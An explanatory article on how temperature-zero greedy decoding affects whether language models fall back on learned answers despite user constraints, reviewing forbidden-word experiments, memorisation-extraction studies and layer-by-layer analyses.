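# Temperature-zero decoding and whether language models follow learned patterns over user constraints

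## Greedy decoding, learned priors and user constraints

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They learn to do this from enormous collections of human writing, and their developers then train them further to follow instructions. The patterns learned from that writing are usually compatible with a user's instructions, but sometimes they conflict. For example, a user might ask, "What is the capital of France? Do not use the word Paris." A sensible reply would be "the city on the Seine", or an admission that no other name will do, but models often reply "Paris". *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) opens with this example and traces 2,500 similar prompts through one small open model.

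A plausible reason language models follow learned patterns over user constraints is temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word. Researchers often test models at temperature zero, where the model always picks the highest-scoring word. If training has made the familiar word score highest, temperature zero might cause the failure or make it worse. It might also make failures rarer, or merely expose an existing tendency.

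### How a model picks its next token

A model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of them. Given the text so far, it computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. These raw scores, called logits, can be any real numbers, so a function called the softmax turns them into probabilities. Write $z_v$ for the score of token $v$ and $T$ for the temperature. The probability of $v$, in the form that *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives, is then

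$$P_T(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}},$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At $T = 1$ these are the model's own probabilities. A lower temperature widens the gaps between the scores, so the leading token gains at the expense of the rest, and a higher one narrows them.

The program still has to pick a token. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares sampling to throwing a dart at a line divided into one piece per token, with each piece as long as that token's probability. Greedy decoding always picks the token with the longest piece. Either way, the program adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation.

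The formula has no value at $T = 0$, where it would divide by zero. But as $T$ falls towards zero all the probability moves to the highest-scoring token, so greedy decoding is the limit of the formula, and "temperature zero" is its everyday name. Under it, as Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, note, one continuation has probability 1 and every other has probability 0. (On paper, at least: hosted models can still differ from run to run at this setting.)

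The logits depend on everything in the current context, including a user's instruction such as "Do not use the word Paris." No later stage checks the answer against that instruction. The logits therefore reflect both the association between France and Paris that the model learned in training and any effect the instruction has on that association. That effect can be large. In Rana's forbidden-word experiments, on prompts where the forbidden word started with a probability of at least 0.8, the instruction lowered that probability by an average of 0.90 when the model complied and only 0.19 when it failed.

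Temperature is applied after the model has scored the possible next tokens, and the formula does not distinguish tokens that follow learned patterns from tokens that follow the user's constraints. The top-ranked token may be the familiar answer on one prompt and the compliant answer on another, so adding randomness does not necessarily make the output more compliant.

### A choice between two answers

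Suppose only two continuations matter, the familiar one with probability $p$ at $T = 1$ and the compliant one with probability $1 - p$. A token's probability is proportional to $e^{z}$, so dividing its score by $T$ amounts to raising its probability to the power $1/T$. Rescaling the two results so that they add up to one gives the probability of the familiar answer at temperature $T$:

$$p_T = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}.$$

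Halving the temperature squares the odds on the familiar answer. If $p = 0.6$, the odds go from 3:2 to 9:4, which raises the probability to 69%. If $p = 0.4$, they go from 2:3 to 4:9, which lowers it to 31%. At temperature zero, the probabilities are 100% and 0%.

Temperature divides every score by the same positive number, so it never changes which option ranks first. It can still raise or lower the violation rate, which is the share of outputs that break a stated constraint. Over a set of prompts, this rate is the average probability of the forbidden option at $T = 1$, and the fraction of prompts on which that option ranks first at $T = 0$. The last two rows below describe invented sets of 100 prompts to show how far apart these quantities can be.

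| Prompts | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, p = 0.6 | 60% | 69% | 100% |
| One prompt, p = 0.4 | 40% | 31% | 0% |
| 70 prompts with p = 0.6 and 30 with p = 0.1 | 45% | 49% | 70% |
| 30 prompts with p = 0.9 and 70 with p = 0.2 | 41% | 34% | 30% |

Decoding at temperature zero can change a model's benchmark score without changing how well the model takes the constraint into account. The score will be much lower than with sampling if the familiar answer is slightly more probable on most items, and higher if the answer that follows the instruction is usually more probable by a modest margin.

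The two-way case leaves out that there is often one obvious way to break a constraint and many ways to keep it. Suppose the forbidden answer "Paris" has a probability of 40%, and three compliant openings have 20% each. Sampling at $T = 1$ complies 60% of the time, but greedy decoding produces "Paris" every time because it is the top token. At $T = 0.5$, the probability of "Paris" rises to 57%. Greedy decoding therefore breaks the constraint whenever the forbidden opening is more probable than the strongest compliant one, whose probability may be well under a half. The reverse can happen when the forbidden answer has several possible openings and the compliant answer has a single standard form.

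Real answers also run to many tokens, and Aboulalaâ points out that picking the best next token, as greedy decoding does, is not the same as picking the best whole answer. A reply that begins "The capital is" has not yet broken any rule. Once a random draw selects a different token, the model computes later scores from a different text. The claim that temperature doesn't change the ranking therefore holds for each next token, given the text so far, but does not extend to complete answers.

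### Four conflicts that look alike

A *learned prior* is what a model tends to produce from its training without the user's constraint. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), which studies such conflicts in code generation, defines a model's "parametric knowledge" in nearly the same way, as its response to the query alone. A *user constraint* is a condition in the prompt that a correct answer must meet. It may forbid a word, method or library, or change a premise. *Reversion* means giving the familiar answer or using the familiar method even though the constraint rules it out.

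A model can fail to follow an instruction without reverting to a learned pattern. If a user asks for twice the answer to a sum and the model gets the sum wrong, the error reveals little about the model's habits. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, therefore count failures only on items that the model answers correctly under the ordinary instruction. They asked models from the Qwen3.5 family to pick a wrong option in multiple-choice questions, report the opposite sentiment, or double a numerical answer. On one reading-comprehension set, the smallest model still chose the right option in about 96% of the cases it could solve, and the largest did so in about 4%. They used greedy decoding throughout, so these figures measure reversion cleanly but don't show how temperature affects it.

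Even with that definition, people conflate several behaviours that probably have different causes. One is reciting memorised text. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. One winning task asked for a quote ending in "heavy" and supplied the opening, "Absence makes the heart grow". Most model families from that period got worse at this as they grew, and GPT-4 scored below chance. Much newer models still make a loosely similar mistake. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, took well-known riddles and removed the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday (Friday is the horse). In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and there is nothing to solve. Nine models, with extended reasoning off, got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right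 and 50.7% of the altered ones, and the better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to get the altered one wrong. These tests were run at temperature 1, so models can fall back on a familiar solution without greedy decoding, whether or not greedy decoding adds to the effect.

A false statement in a prompt is different from a user constraint. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the capital of Poland. The user has asserted something false without telling the model to treat it as true, so the right answer is not obvious and may well be "Warsaw". In contrast, a prompt from the McKenzie contest explicitly redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit, so answering "3" is plainly reversion. Results in the Poland case are also sensitive to wording. For one model,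 Qwen3-14B, changing only the wording of the question moved the share of remembered answers by 95 percentage points.

Other tests forbid a model's habitual techniques, mostly in programming. *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity* (2024) introduced a procedure called denial prompting, which lets a model solve a problem, detects the techniques in its solution (such as recursion or a hashmap), bans one of them, and asks again, adding a ban each round. An example in *CreativityPrism* (2025) forbids the "for" loop, then also the "if" statement, then also the "while" loop. *CreativeBench* (2026) builds six or seven cumulative bans for each problem. The two-option arithmetic fits these tests less neatly because a model can express a technique in many different token sequences, whereas a memorized sentence has only one. If the bans come from one model's solutions and a different model is tested,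 some bans will forbid techniques that the second model would never have used.

The last of the four is copying a pattern from earlier in the conversation. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) had a user tell the model to answer every question with "USA", then inserted up to 50 ready-made replies in the model's name that all read "EU". Across this and similar fixed-phrase tests, the average rate of following the instruction ranged from 1% to 99% among 13 models. Nothing in training makes "EU" the natural answer to an arbitrary question. Models learn the general tendency to continue patterns in training, but this particular pattern comes from the prompt, so the behaviour is related to reversion rather than a clear example of it. The distinction is not sharp, though, because training also affected the results. Claude Opus 4.6 followed its instruction in 87% of trials when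 the required phrase was true or in line with its training ("I love being helpful"), and in 6% when the phrase was false or contrary to its training.

A model's learned habits can also conflict with the patterns in its context. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found this with four coding agents in *Precedent or Intent?*. Without example code, all four made the same default choice on each of six points of style. When the existing code consistently did the opposite and the task asked them to follow its conventions, they dropped the default in 359 of 360 trials. In a smaller test, two of the agents were given a written rule that contradicted the existing code, and they followed the rule in 59 of 60 trials. With no guidance, they made the choice the rule called for in none of 60. An agent that ignores a user's rule may therefore be copying the existing code rather than following its own habits.

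### Where a learned prior comes from

Some evidence suggests that learned priors come from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained each of two pretrained models on its own instruction data and on the other's. Across 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by how a choice is framed, models that shared a pretrained base resembled each other more than models that shared instruction data. The study measured biases of judgement rather than the use of forbidden words, so its findings apply here only by analogy.

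Later training can also strengthen a prior. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on short false statements. The base models went along with the statement in 65% to 87% of cases, and the tuned models in 22% to 37%. Training meant to make models follow the user thus made them rely on remembered facts more often, although the gap nearly vanished when a longer, coherent passage supported the false claim. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the effect of further training varied in direction. It lowered the share of remembered answers by about 13 points in the Qwen3 family and raised it by about 21 in the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models.

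A model's output alone rarely shows how the model learned to produce it. "Paris" looks the same whether it comes from millions of web pages or from later training that rewarded short, correct answers. Even word-for-word reproduction is weaker evidence of memorisation than it seems. Cooper and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter model on ten-token passages from Wikipedia and found that it reproduced passages it had never seen about a quarter as often as passages from its training data, because they were predictable. Showing that a model has memorised something, they argue, requires a matched comparison with text it cannot have memorised. Tracing a habit to one stage of training requires the model from before and after that stage, which only the developer has for most commercial systems.

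### Three views of temperature zero

One view is that greedy decoding favours the memorised answer, because always taking the top token makes a slightly more likely answer certain and excludes the random samples that would have avoided it. Another is that the scores determine the outcome before decoding, so temperature zero only shows which answer training and the instruction have together made most likely. The opposing practical view is that low temperature protects constraints, because once the instruction has made a compliant answer the most likely, random sampling mostly adds chances to break them.

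## The view that greedy decoding favours the memorised answer

The main argument for this view is that a memorised answer usually has one standard wording, while the acceptable alternatives share the remaining probability. The more alternatives there are, the lower the probability at which the forbidden answer can still rank first. Suppose a model is told not to answer "Paris", but still gives "Paris" a probability of 0.30 and seven compliant openings 0.10 each. Sampling at $T = 1$ breaks the rule 30% of the time, while greedy decoding breaks it every time.

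Temperatures between 1 and 0 give results between these two. "Paris" starts out three times as likely as any one rival, and temperature raises that ratio to the power $1/T$, so the violation rate is

$$\frac{3^{1/T}}{3^{1/T} + 7}.$$

That comes to 41% at $T = 0.7$, 56% at $T = 0.5$ and 97% at $T = 0.2$. More compliant alternatives widen the gap. With $n$ equally likely compliant openings, greedy decoding fails whenever the forbidden opening has a probability above $1/(n+1)$. With 19 compliant openings, a forbidden one with a probability of 6% is still the most likely, so a model that would comply in 94% of random samples never complies under greedy decoding.

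Aboulalaâ makes the same point about text in general. If a continuation is right in 45% of similar contexts, a model that always writes it, rather than 45% of the time, over-represents it. The view is correct to the extent that greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, and an answer with a single standard wording has a good chance of supplying that token.

The example assumes that the compliant replies start with different tokens, but real ones often don't. "The city on the Seine" and "The City of Light" both begin with "The", so their probabilities add up at the first token, and "The" may be more likely than "Paris". The example also requires the forbidden answer to be the most likely first token while having less than half the probability. Rana's averages suggest that many prompts don't meet this condition, because the instruction either removed nearly all of a strongly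 favoured word's probability or left the word well ahead. In the second case, sampling would also fail more often than not.

### Committing to an opening

A reply can go wrong before it reaches a word the user has forbidden, because greedy decoding always takes the most likely opening, even if only the familiar word fits after it. For example, if the user has forbidden "Paris", a reply that begins "The capital of France is" has hardly any other way to continue.

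Greedy decoding can produce a forbidden answer even when the model's most probable complete answer is compliant. Suppose a reply begins with "The" (probability 0.6) or "It" (0.4), and everything after that word is chosen in a single step. After "The", the probability is 0.4 for "capital is Paris" and 0.3 for each of two compliant endings. After "It", the probability is 0.9 for "lies on the Seine" and 0.1 for another compliant ending. The most probable complete answer is "It lies on the Seine", at 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, compared with 0.24 for "The capital is Paris". Greedy decoding selects "The" because it is the more probable first word, then the most probable ending, which gives the forbidden answer.

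The same mechanism can also work in the user's favour. Keep the numbers, but let "It" lead to "It is Paris" with probability 0.9, and let all three endings after "The" comply. The forbidden answer is now the most probable complete answer, and greedy decoding avoids it. These are the violation rates in the two cases:

| Where "Paris" appears | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After "The", the likelier opening | 24% | 33% | 100% |
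| After "It", the less likely opening | 36% | 30% | 0% |

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, describe the pattern behind the "It is Paris" case. They show that low temperature favours a token with several unlikely continuations over a token with a few likely ones. They contrast this with the power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power and then rescales the results. With a power of 2, this would raise the probability of "It is Paris" from 36% to 51%, whereas halving the temperature lowers it to 30%. A later paper with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), gives a two-token example of the same behaviour. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) finds that existing methods fail to sample accurately from the power distribution with a realistic amount of computing.

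In real models, greedy output often differs from the most probable text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) compared greedy decoding with beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and so comes closer to the most probable complete text. The two methods produced the same output only 45% of the time.

Memorised text is probably more like "It is Paris" than "The capital is Paris", because once a memorised sentence has begun, each next token is close to certain. Early commitment therefore favours the memorised answer only when that answer also has the most likely opening. Otherwise, greedy decoding steers the reply away from the memorised text.

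### Reciting text from the training data

Researchers who study privacy and copyright have measured how decoding affects recitation. They give a model the beginning of a passage from its training data and check whether it continues the passage word for word. Most of them used greedy decoding, and some argued that randomness would only be a hindrance. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization via probabilistic extraction*, compared greedy decoding with repeated sampling. They supplied the first 50 tokens of each of 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, a company archive in the training data of the Pythia models. They then looked for the next 50 tokens, either in one greedy answer or in random samples drawn at $T = 1$ from the 40 most likely tokens. Pythia dates from 2023, so the rates they measured are out of date.

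The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model reproduced 1.3% of the passages with one greedy answer per passage, and 9.04% with enough random samples. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. Even with very large numbers of samples, the smaller model reproduced emails from outside its training data far less often, so very few of these matches were accidental.

Reaching the higher figures takes a great many samples. If a passage has probability $q$ of appearing in one random answer, the probability that it appears at least once in $n$ answers is

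$$1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

Hayes and colleagues counted the passages for which this probability reached a chosen level. To match the greedy rate on the smaller model, sampling needed more than 17 answers when the level was 50% and more than 169 when it was 99.9%. Both figures imply that about 1.3% of passages had at least a 4% chance of appearing in any single answer. With fewer than ten answers, almost no passages reached the 99.9% level.

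Greedy decoding reveals more memorised text than sampling does in a single answer, although repeated sampling reveals more over many answers. On this evidence, temperature zero makes recitation more likely for a user who asks only once.

This result carries over only partly to user constraints, because the experiment measured the models' tendency to recite memorised text without any instruction against it. The difference between greedy decoding and random sampling also depends on the length of the passage. If every correct token has a probability of 0.98, greedy decoding reproduces all 50 tokens, while a random sample does so only 36% of the time. Breaking a user's rule may take only one forbidden word, which gives random sampling far fewer chances to depart from the learned pattern.

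One of the Enron passages also shows how committing to a token early can prevent greedy decoding from reproducing memorised text. The 12-billion-parameter model's greedy output matched the first 36 tokens of the passage. The next token of the original ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different one, and the rest of the output diverged. If it had chosen the original token, every remaining token of the original would have ranked first. Random sampling reproduced the whole passage with a probability of 16.2%.

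Greedy decoding can misrank two models by how much text they have memorised. In a greedy test, Pythia 1B showed more memorised text than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size trained on the same dataset. When Hayes and colleagues used sampling, GPT-Neo had the higher memorisation rate at every number of samples, for the same required level of certainty.

Later work mostly measures memorisation with probabilities. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) points out that one pass through the model is enough to calculate the probability of a whole passage, which takes less compute than generating a greedy answer and checking it. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives both definitions. The greedy definition requires an exact match, while a conservative version of the probabilistic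 definition counts a passage as memorised if sampling would produce it at least once in a thousand attempts. A passage can therefore fail the greedy test even if the model would produce it quite often when sampled.

### One greedy answer against several samples

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, extend this criticism to the evaluation of language models in general. They argue that a single greedy run hides both what a model can do and how easily it fails, and that scoring one fixed answer per question rewards memorising a benchmark. Their first experiment uses four tasks from GLUE, an older set of language-understanding tests. In one of them, for example, the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. The researchers rewrote the items in three ways that should leave the right label unchanged: paraphrases, small changes of wording, and rewrites meant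 to confuse. They then computed a robustness ratio,

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{paraphrased}} + A_{\text{perturbed}} + A_{\text{adversarial}}}{3\,A_{\text{original}}},$$

where each $A$ is the accuracy on one version of the items. A ratio of 1 means that rewording costs the model nothing.

Seventeen models were each tested with one greedy answer and with a majority vote over ten samples at $T = 0.7$. Claude's ratios across the four tasks were 0.79 to 0.82 with greedy decoding and 0.85 to 0.91 with the vote. GPT-4o's were 0.75 to 0.84 with greedy decoding and 0.87 to 0.93 with the vote. The vote usually did better, but greedy decoding did slightly better for Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B on the task of judging whether a sentence is positive or negative.

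The comparison changes both the temperature and the voting, so it cannot show which of them made the difference. Voting can raise accuracy even when the temperature stays the same. In Joshi and colleagues' own example, a model returns the right label in 60% of samples, and a majority vote over nine samples at the same temperature is right 73% of the time.

A majority vote is also an odd way to represent randomness, because chance affects the result less as the number of samples grows and the vote settles on the label the model gives most often. The experiment therefore compares the label that greedy decoding produces with the label that has the most total probability. These can differ, as in the "Paris" example, when several wordings of the right label together have more probability than the single most likely wording of a wrong one. Joshi and colleagues call such items "hidden majority"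 cases. But their GLUE prompts required a constrained format, such as A, B or C, which leaves little room for different wordings. If the model writes only the letter, the vote and the greedy answer should usually agree, so the size and regularity of the reported gap are hard to explain.

The ratio also has a weakness, since it falls when accuracy on the original items rises. A model that scores 72% on the rewritten items has a ratio of 0.80 if it scored 90% on the originals, and 0.90 if it scored 80%. GLUE labels are also different from user constraints, because the items have right answers but no instruction that rules out the answer the model would otherwise give.

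The instruction-following experiment comes closer to the question. It uses InstruSum, a benchmark in which the model summarises a news article according to written requirements. Joshi and colleagues turned each requirement into checks on length, on words to include, on phrases to avoid and on style, and had another language model judge the content. A summary succeeded only if it passed every check. They compared one greedy summary with the best of eight random ones. These are the results for three of the models:

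| Model | Greedy, full success | Best of eight, full success | Greedy, "avoid" score | Best of eight, "avoid" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 | 48% | 64% | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Mixtral-8×22B | 49% | 68% | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-2 | 30% | 35% | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The "avoid" score, the closest measure here to a test of forbidden words, hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from length and style. For LLaMA-3, the length score rose from 0.63 to 0.72 and the style score from 0.58 to 0.69.

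More seriously, the procedure chose the best of eight summaries using the same constraint scores that the researchers then used to grade it. This selection can raise the score even if a single random sample typically does worse than the greedy summary. Suppose a random summary had a 12% chance of meeting every requirement, for any article. The chance that at least one of eight would succeed is $1 - 0.88^8$, or 64%, which is LLaMA-3's best-of-eight score. Single samples could therefore do much worse than greedy decoding's 48%. The paper describes a run with one random sample per article, which would have allowed a direct comparison, but its results table gives only the greedy and best-of-eight scores.

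The remaining experiments in *Stochastic CHAOS* have the same difficulty. In classifying the sentiment and sarcasm of short texts from a few worked examples, greedy decoding scored 8 to 22 percentage points lower than a vote over 16 samples for most models. On reasoning problems, a model gets credit if any of 16 attempts is right. The safety experiment counts a failure if any of eight answers to a harmful request is harmful. LLaMA-3.1-8B failed on 6% of prompts with greedy decoding and 32% with eight samples. If all prompts were equally risky, a 4.7% chance of harm per sample would produce the 32%, so each sampled answer might have been slightly safer than the greedy one. On the paper's own interpretation, sampling exposes more broken rules, which is the opposite of what one would expect if greedy decoding caused them.

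Some of these numbers may also not be measurements. The caption of one accuracy graph in the sentiment experiment contains the label "Placeholder", the table of reasoning results refers to "simulated values", and the safety table refers to "our simulations". The paper also reports the InstruSum results inconsistently. The largest gains from sampling are about 10 to 13 percentage points in its graph, but 16 for LLaMA-3 and 19 for Mixtral-8×22B in its table. *Stochastic CHAOS* is best read as a statement of the argument and is weak evidence for it.

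### Fewer repeats, more new failures

A cleaner comparison takes one answer at a time and changes only the temperature. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) does this with Little Alchemy 2, a video game in which players combine elements to discover new ones (e.g. water and fire make steam). GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, all from 2024, played 500 turns at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, with five runs at each setting. The prompt listed the elements discovered so far and the outcome of every earlier attempt, so a model that repeated a failed combination did so with the earlier failure in its context.

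In the larger models, such repeats became less frequent as the temperature rose. Of the experiments described here, this one supports the view most directly, because only the temperature changed. But most of the new combinations failed too. Scores improved moderately, and all three models did best at $T = 1$, yet on average none matched the 42 elements that people found in 500 turns.

The rules of the game explain much of this. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs (about 1.3%) produce anything, so a random departure from a failed pair usually leads to another failure. Pan and colleagues also estimated that higher temperatures made the models favour elements they had used less often, but had no measurable effect on whether they favoured elements that open up many further combinations. Similarly, when a user has banned a library, a random draw may avoid it and still produce a program that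 doesn't work.

The repeats resemble reversion only loosely, because the model learns that a pair is useless from the game's results, not from a user's instruction. The model may also be copying an earlier turn rather than following a pattern learned in training. In a further test, however, Pan and colleagues explicitly told GPT-4o to check its past attempts and avoid repeating them, gave it advice on strategy, and asked it to reason step by step. GPT-4o found 43 elements on average, which was not a significant improvement, and it continued to repeat combinations. That test ran at $T = 1$, so greedy decoding cannot have caused the repeats.

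## The view that the outcome is set before a token is chosen

Since GPT-4o kept repeating failed combinations in the alchemy game even at $T = 1$, the obvious place to look next is the scores. If the familiar word still scores highest although the user has forbidden it, the instruction has already failed before the decoder does anything, and greedy decoding only makes the failure visible. A higher temperature might hide the failure some of the time, but it would not repair it. (Unlike temperature, some decoding methods, such as context-aware decoding, can change which token ranks first.)

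For a single greedy token, this view is true by definition. It is informative only if something measurable before decoding predicts which prompts will fail, and if the model's probabilities are usually so far from an even split that the choice of decoder makes little difference. Rana's forbidden-word experiments are relevant to both conditions.

### Semantic pressure

Rana used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from 2024 with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each of the 2,500 prompts has one obvious one-word answer. The prompts include idioms ("Spill the ___"), facts ("Water freezes at zero degrees ___"), common sense ("A hammer is used to drive in ___") and some deliberately surreal sentences. To check that the answers were obvious, Rana had another language model answer each candidate prompt without seeing the intended word, and dropped the prompt if the model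 gave a different word.

The model received each prompt in two forms. One asked for exactly one English word, and the other added an instruction such as "Do not use the word 'beans' anywhere in your answer." For each form, the model gave 16 random answers and one greedy answer. The random answers used a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p setting of 0.9, so the program drew each token from the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities added up to at least 90%.

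*Semantic pressure*, written $P_0$, is the probability that the answer's first word is the forbidden word when nobody has forbidden it:

$$P_0 = \sum_v P(v)\,P(\text{the word ends here} \mid v).$$

Here $v$ runs over the ways of writing the word, such as "Paris", "paris" and "PARIS", each with and without a space in front. The second factor excludes longer words, so "Parisian" does not count as "Paris". $P_1$ is the same probability with the instruction in the prompt, and the difference $P_0 - P_1$ is the suppression. If the instruction cuts the probability of "Paris" from 0.95 to 0.10, the suppression is 0.85. A negative value means that forbidding the word made it more likely.

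### Greedy answers and random samples compared

The more strongly the model favoured a word beforehand, the more often it broke the rule. The forbidden word appeared in 5% of random samples when the pressure was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was 0.8 or higher. Rana fitted a logistic curve, the usual S-shaped curve for probabilities, to all 40,000 samples:

$$P(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,2.95 - 2.76 P_0}}.$$

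This gives 5% at a pressure of 0, 17% at 0.5 and 45% at 1. The instruction therefore has a considerable effect, since without it the model's probability of giving the word was at least 80% on the high-pressure prompts.

The curve predicts averages far better than individual cases. It explains 93% of the variance in average violation rate across five pressure groups. For single samples, the corresponding measure of fit is only 0.165, where 0 means no better than always guessing the overall rate. Someone who knows the semantic pressure can estimate how often a large batch of similar prompts will fail, but whether a particular prompt fails depends mostly on other factors.

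Rana does not compare the two decoders directly, but the paper's counts make the comparison possible. The greedy percentages below are calculated from those counts, as are the sampled figures for the middle group and for all prompts, which weight the published group rates by the number of prompts.

| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Greedy answers that broke the rule | Random samples that broke the rule |
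|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 62 (6.2%) | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 593 | 124 (20.9%) | 19.6% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 438 (48.5%) | 43.9% |
| All prompts | 2,500 | 624 (25.0%) | 22.7% |

Greedy decoding did slightly worse at every level of pressure, as the first view predicts, but the size of the difference fits the second view better. Moving from low to high pressure raised the violation rate by about 40 percentage points, while switching from sampling to greedy decoding raised it by less than 5.

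The gap is probably small because the instruction tended either to remove nearly all of the forbidden word's probability or to leave the word much more likely than any alternative. On high-pressure prompts with the instruction, the word's first token had an average probability of 0.86 when the greedy answer broke the rule. When the greedy answer complied, the whole word's average probability was at most 0.10. Few prompts seem to have been near an even split, where the choice of decoder matters most.

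Two features of the experiment probably make this view look stronger than it is, though. The top-p setting makes sampling behave more like greedy decoding, because every draw produces the forbidden word if its probability is 0.9 or more. A one-word answer also has no opening for greedy decoding to commit to, and it leaves little room for probability to be split among many compliant wordings, which can make a forbidden wording the most likely one. A task that asked for a paragraph or a program would be a harder test.

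### The last six layers

If the scores determine the outcome, the next question is how the model computes them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. At each position in the text, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Within each layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions, and the feed-forward network then transforms the information at the current position. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into logits.

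The *logit lens* converts the residual stream after an earlier layer in the same way, as if the model had stopped there. The forbidden word's probability stayed close to zero on all kinds of prompts up to layer 21 and rose only in layers 22 to 27. On high-pressure prompts without the instruction, the probability of the word's first token ended up at 0.94 in the cases that failed once the instruction was added and 0.93 in the cases that succeeded. With the instruction, the figures were 0.86 and 0.22. The 0.22 overstates the forbidden word's probability, because other words can begin with the same token. In the successes, the probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell, whereas in the failures it kept rising.

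The paper's most useful result is probably that the two groups of prompts differed in how far the instruction lowered the score. The groups had equally strong learned priors, so the strength of the prior cannot explain why one group failed.

Rana then split the word's final logit into the amounts that each part of each layer had contributed. At layer 27, on high-pressure prompts with the instruction, the contributions were:

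| Outcome of the greedy answer | Feed-forward network | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Complied | +9.7 | −1.2 |
| Broke the rule | +12.4 | −0.8 |

The feed-forward network raised the forbidden word's score even when the model complied, and attention lowered it slightly. Their combined contribution to the score was about three logits higher when the model failed than when it complied. If every other score stayed the same, that would multiply the word's odds by about 20. But this method tracks only one word's score, and the effect on its odds would be smaller if the network and attention also raised the scores of competing words.

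These are correlations, so Rana also intervened on the model with *activation patching*. Rana ran the model on each prompt with and without the instruction, then copied the residual stream from the run without the instruction into the run with it, one layer at a time, at the position where the answer begins. For 250 prompts, half of them failures, this had no effect before layer 18. In the successes, it raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.24 at layer 26 and 0.38 at layer 27. In the failures, it lowered the probability by up to 0.15, so in those cases the instruction had on average made the word more likely. However, the 250 prompts came evenly from the five pressure groups, which gives low-pressure failures more weight than they have in the full set.

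The 0.38 for layer 27 is the instruction's total effect, because the model computes the next token from the residual stream after that layer, and replacing the stream there must reproduce the probability without the instruction. The more informative finding is that the effect reaches the answer position late, mostly in the last two layers. The lack of an effect in early layers does not mean that they do nothing with the instruction, since later layers can still read it from other positions in the prompt, as Rana notes.

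The model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of the failures and 93% of the successes. These results do not support the simpler explanation that it fails because it pays too little attention to "Do not".

There is some circularity in all these comparisons, because Rana counted a prompt as a failure if its greedy answer contained the forbidden word. A word that wins under greedy decoding must have a fairly high probability, so weak suppression in the failures partly follows from the definition. It also means that the layer-by-layer evidence describes prompts that fail at temperature zero, and reveals little about prompts that fail only in some random samples. And it comes from one small model that gave one-word answers. (An earlier version of the paper had errors in the pressure measure, the logit lens and the patching. Rana reran every experiment, so figures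 from that version are obsolete.)

### Whether naming a word makes it likelier

An instruction that forbids a word usually has to mention it, and a word that has just appeared in a text tends to become more likely to appear again. This effect, called priming, would be a failure inside the model that no temperature setting could undo. In Rana's data, the instruction raised the forbidden word's probability in 27% of the failures and 13% of the successes, or about 16% of all prompts. Such rises were typical of failures at low pressure, where the average was 0.41. Most failures, however, happened without priming. In 40% of failures, the instruction lowered the probability by more than 0.1 but not by enough, and in the remaining 33% it made little difference.

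In a 1987 psychology experiment, people who tried not to think of a white bear found it hard to keep the bear out of their minds. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) looked for a similar effect in nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. Each prompt gave a topic, told the model not to mention a related word, and continued with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. The researchers then measured the forbidden word's probability without having the models write anything.

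In most of the models, the word was far more likely soon after the instruction than after the longest filler texts. The largest difference for Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 13.2 bits, which means the word was about 9,000 times more likely. Coherent text on the same topic generally produced the strongest rebound and repetitive text the weakest. GPT-OSS-20B was the exception, with little or no rebound.

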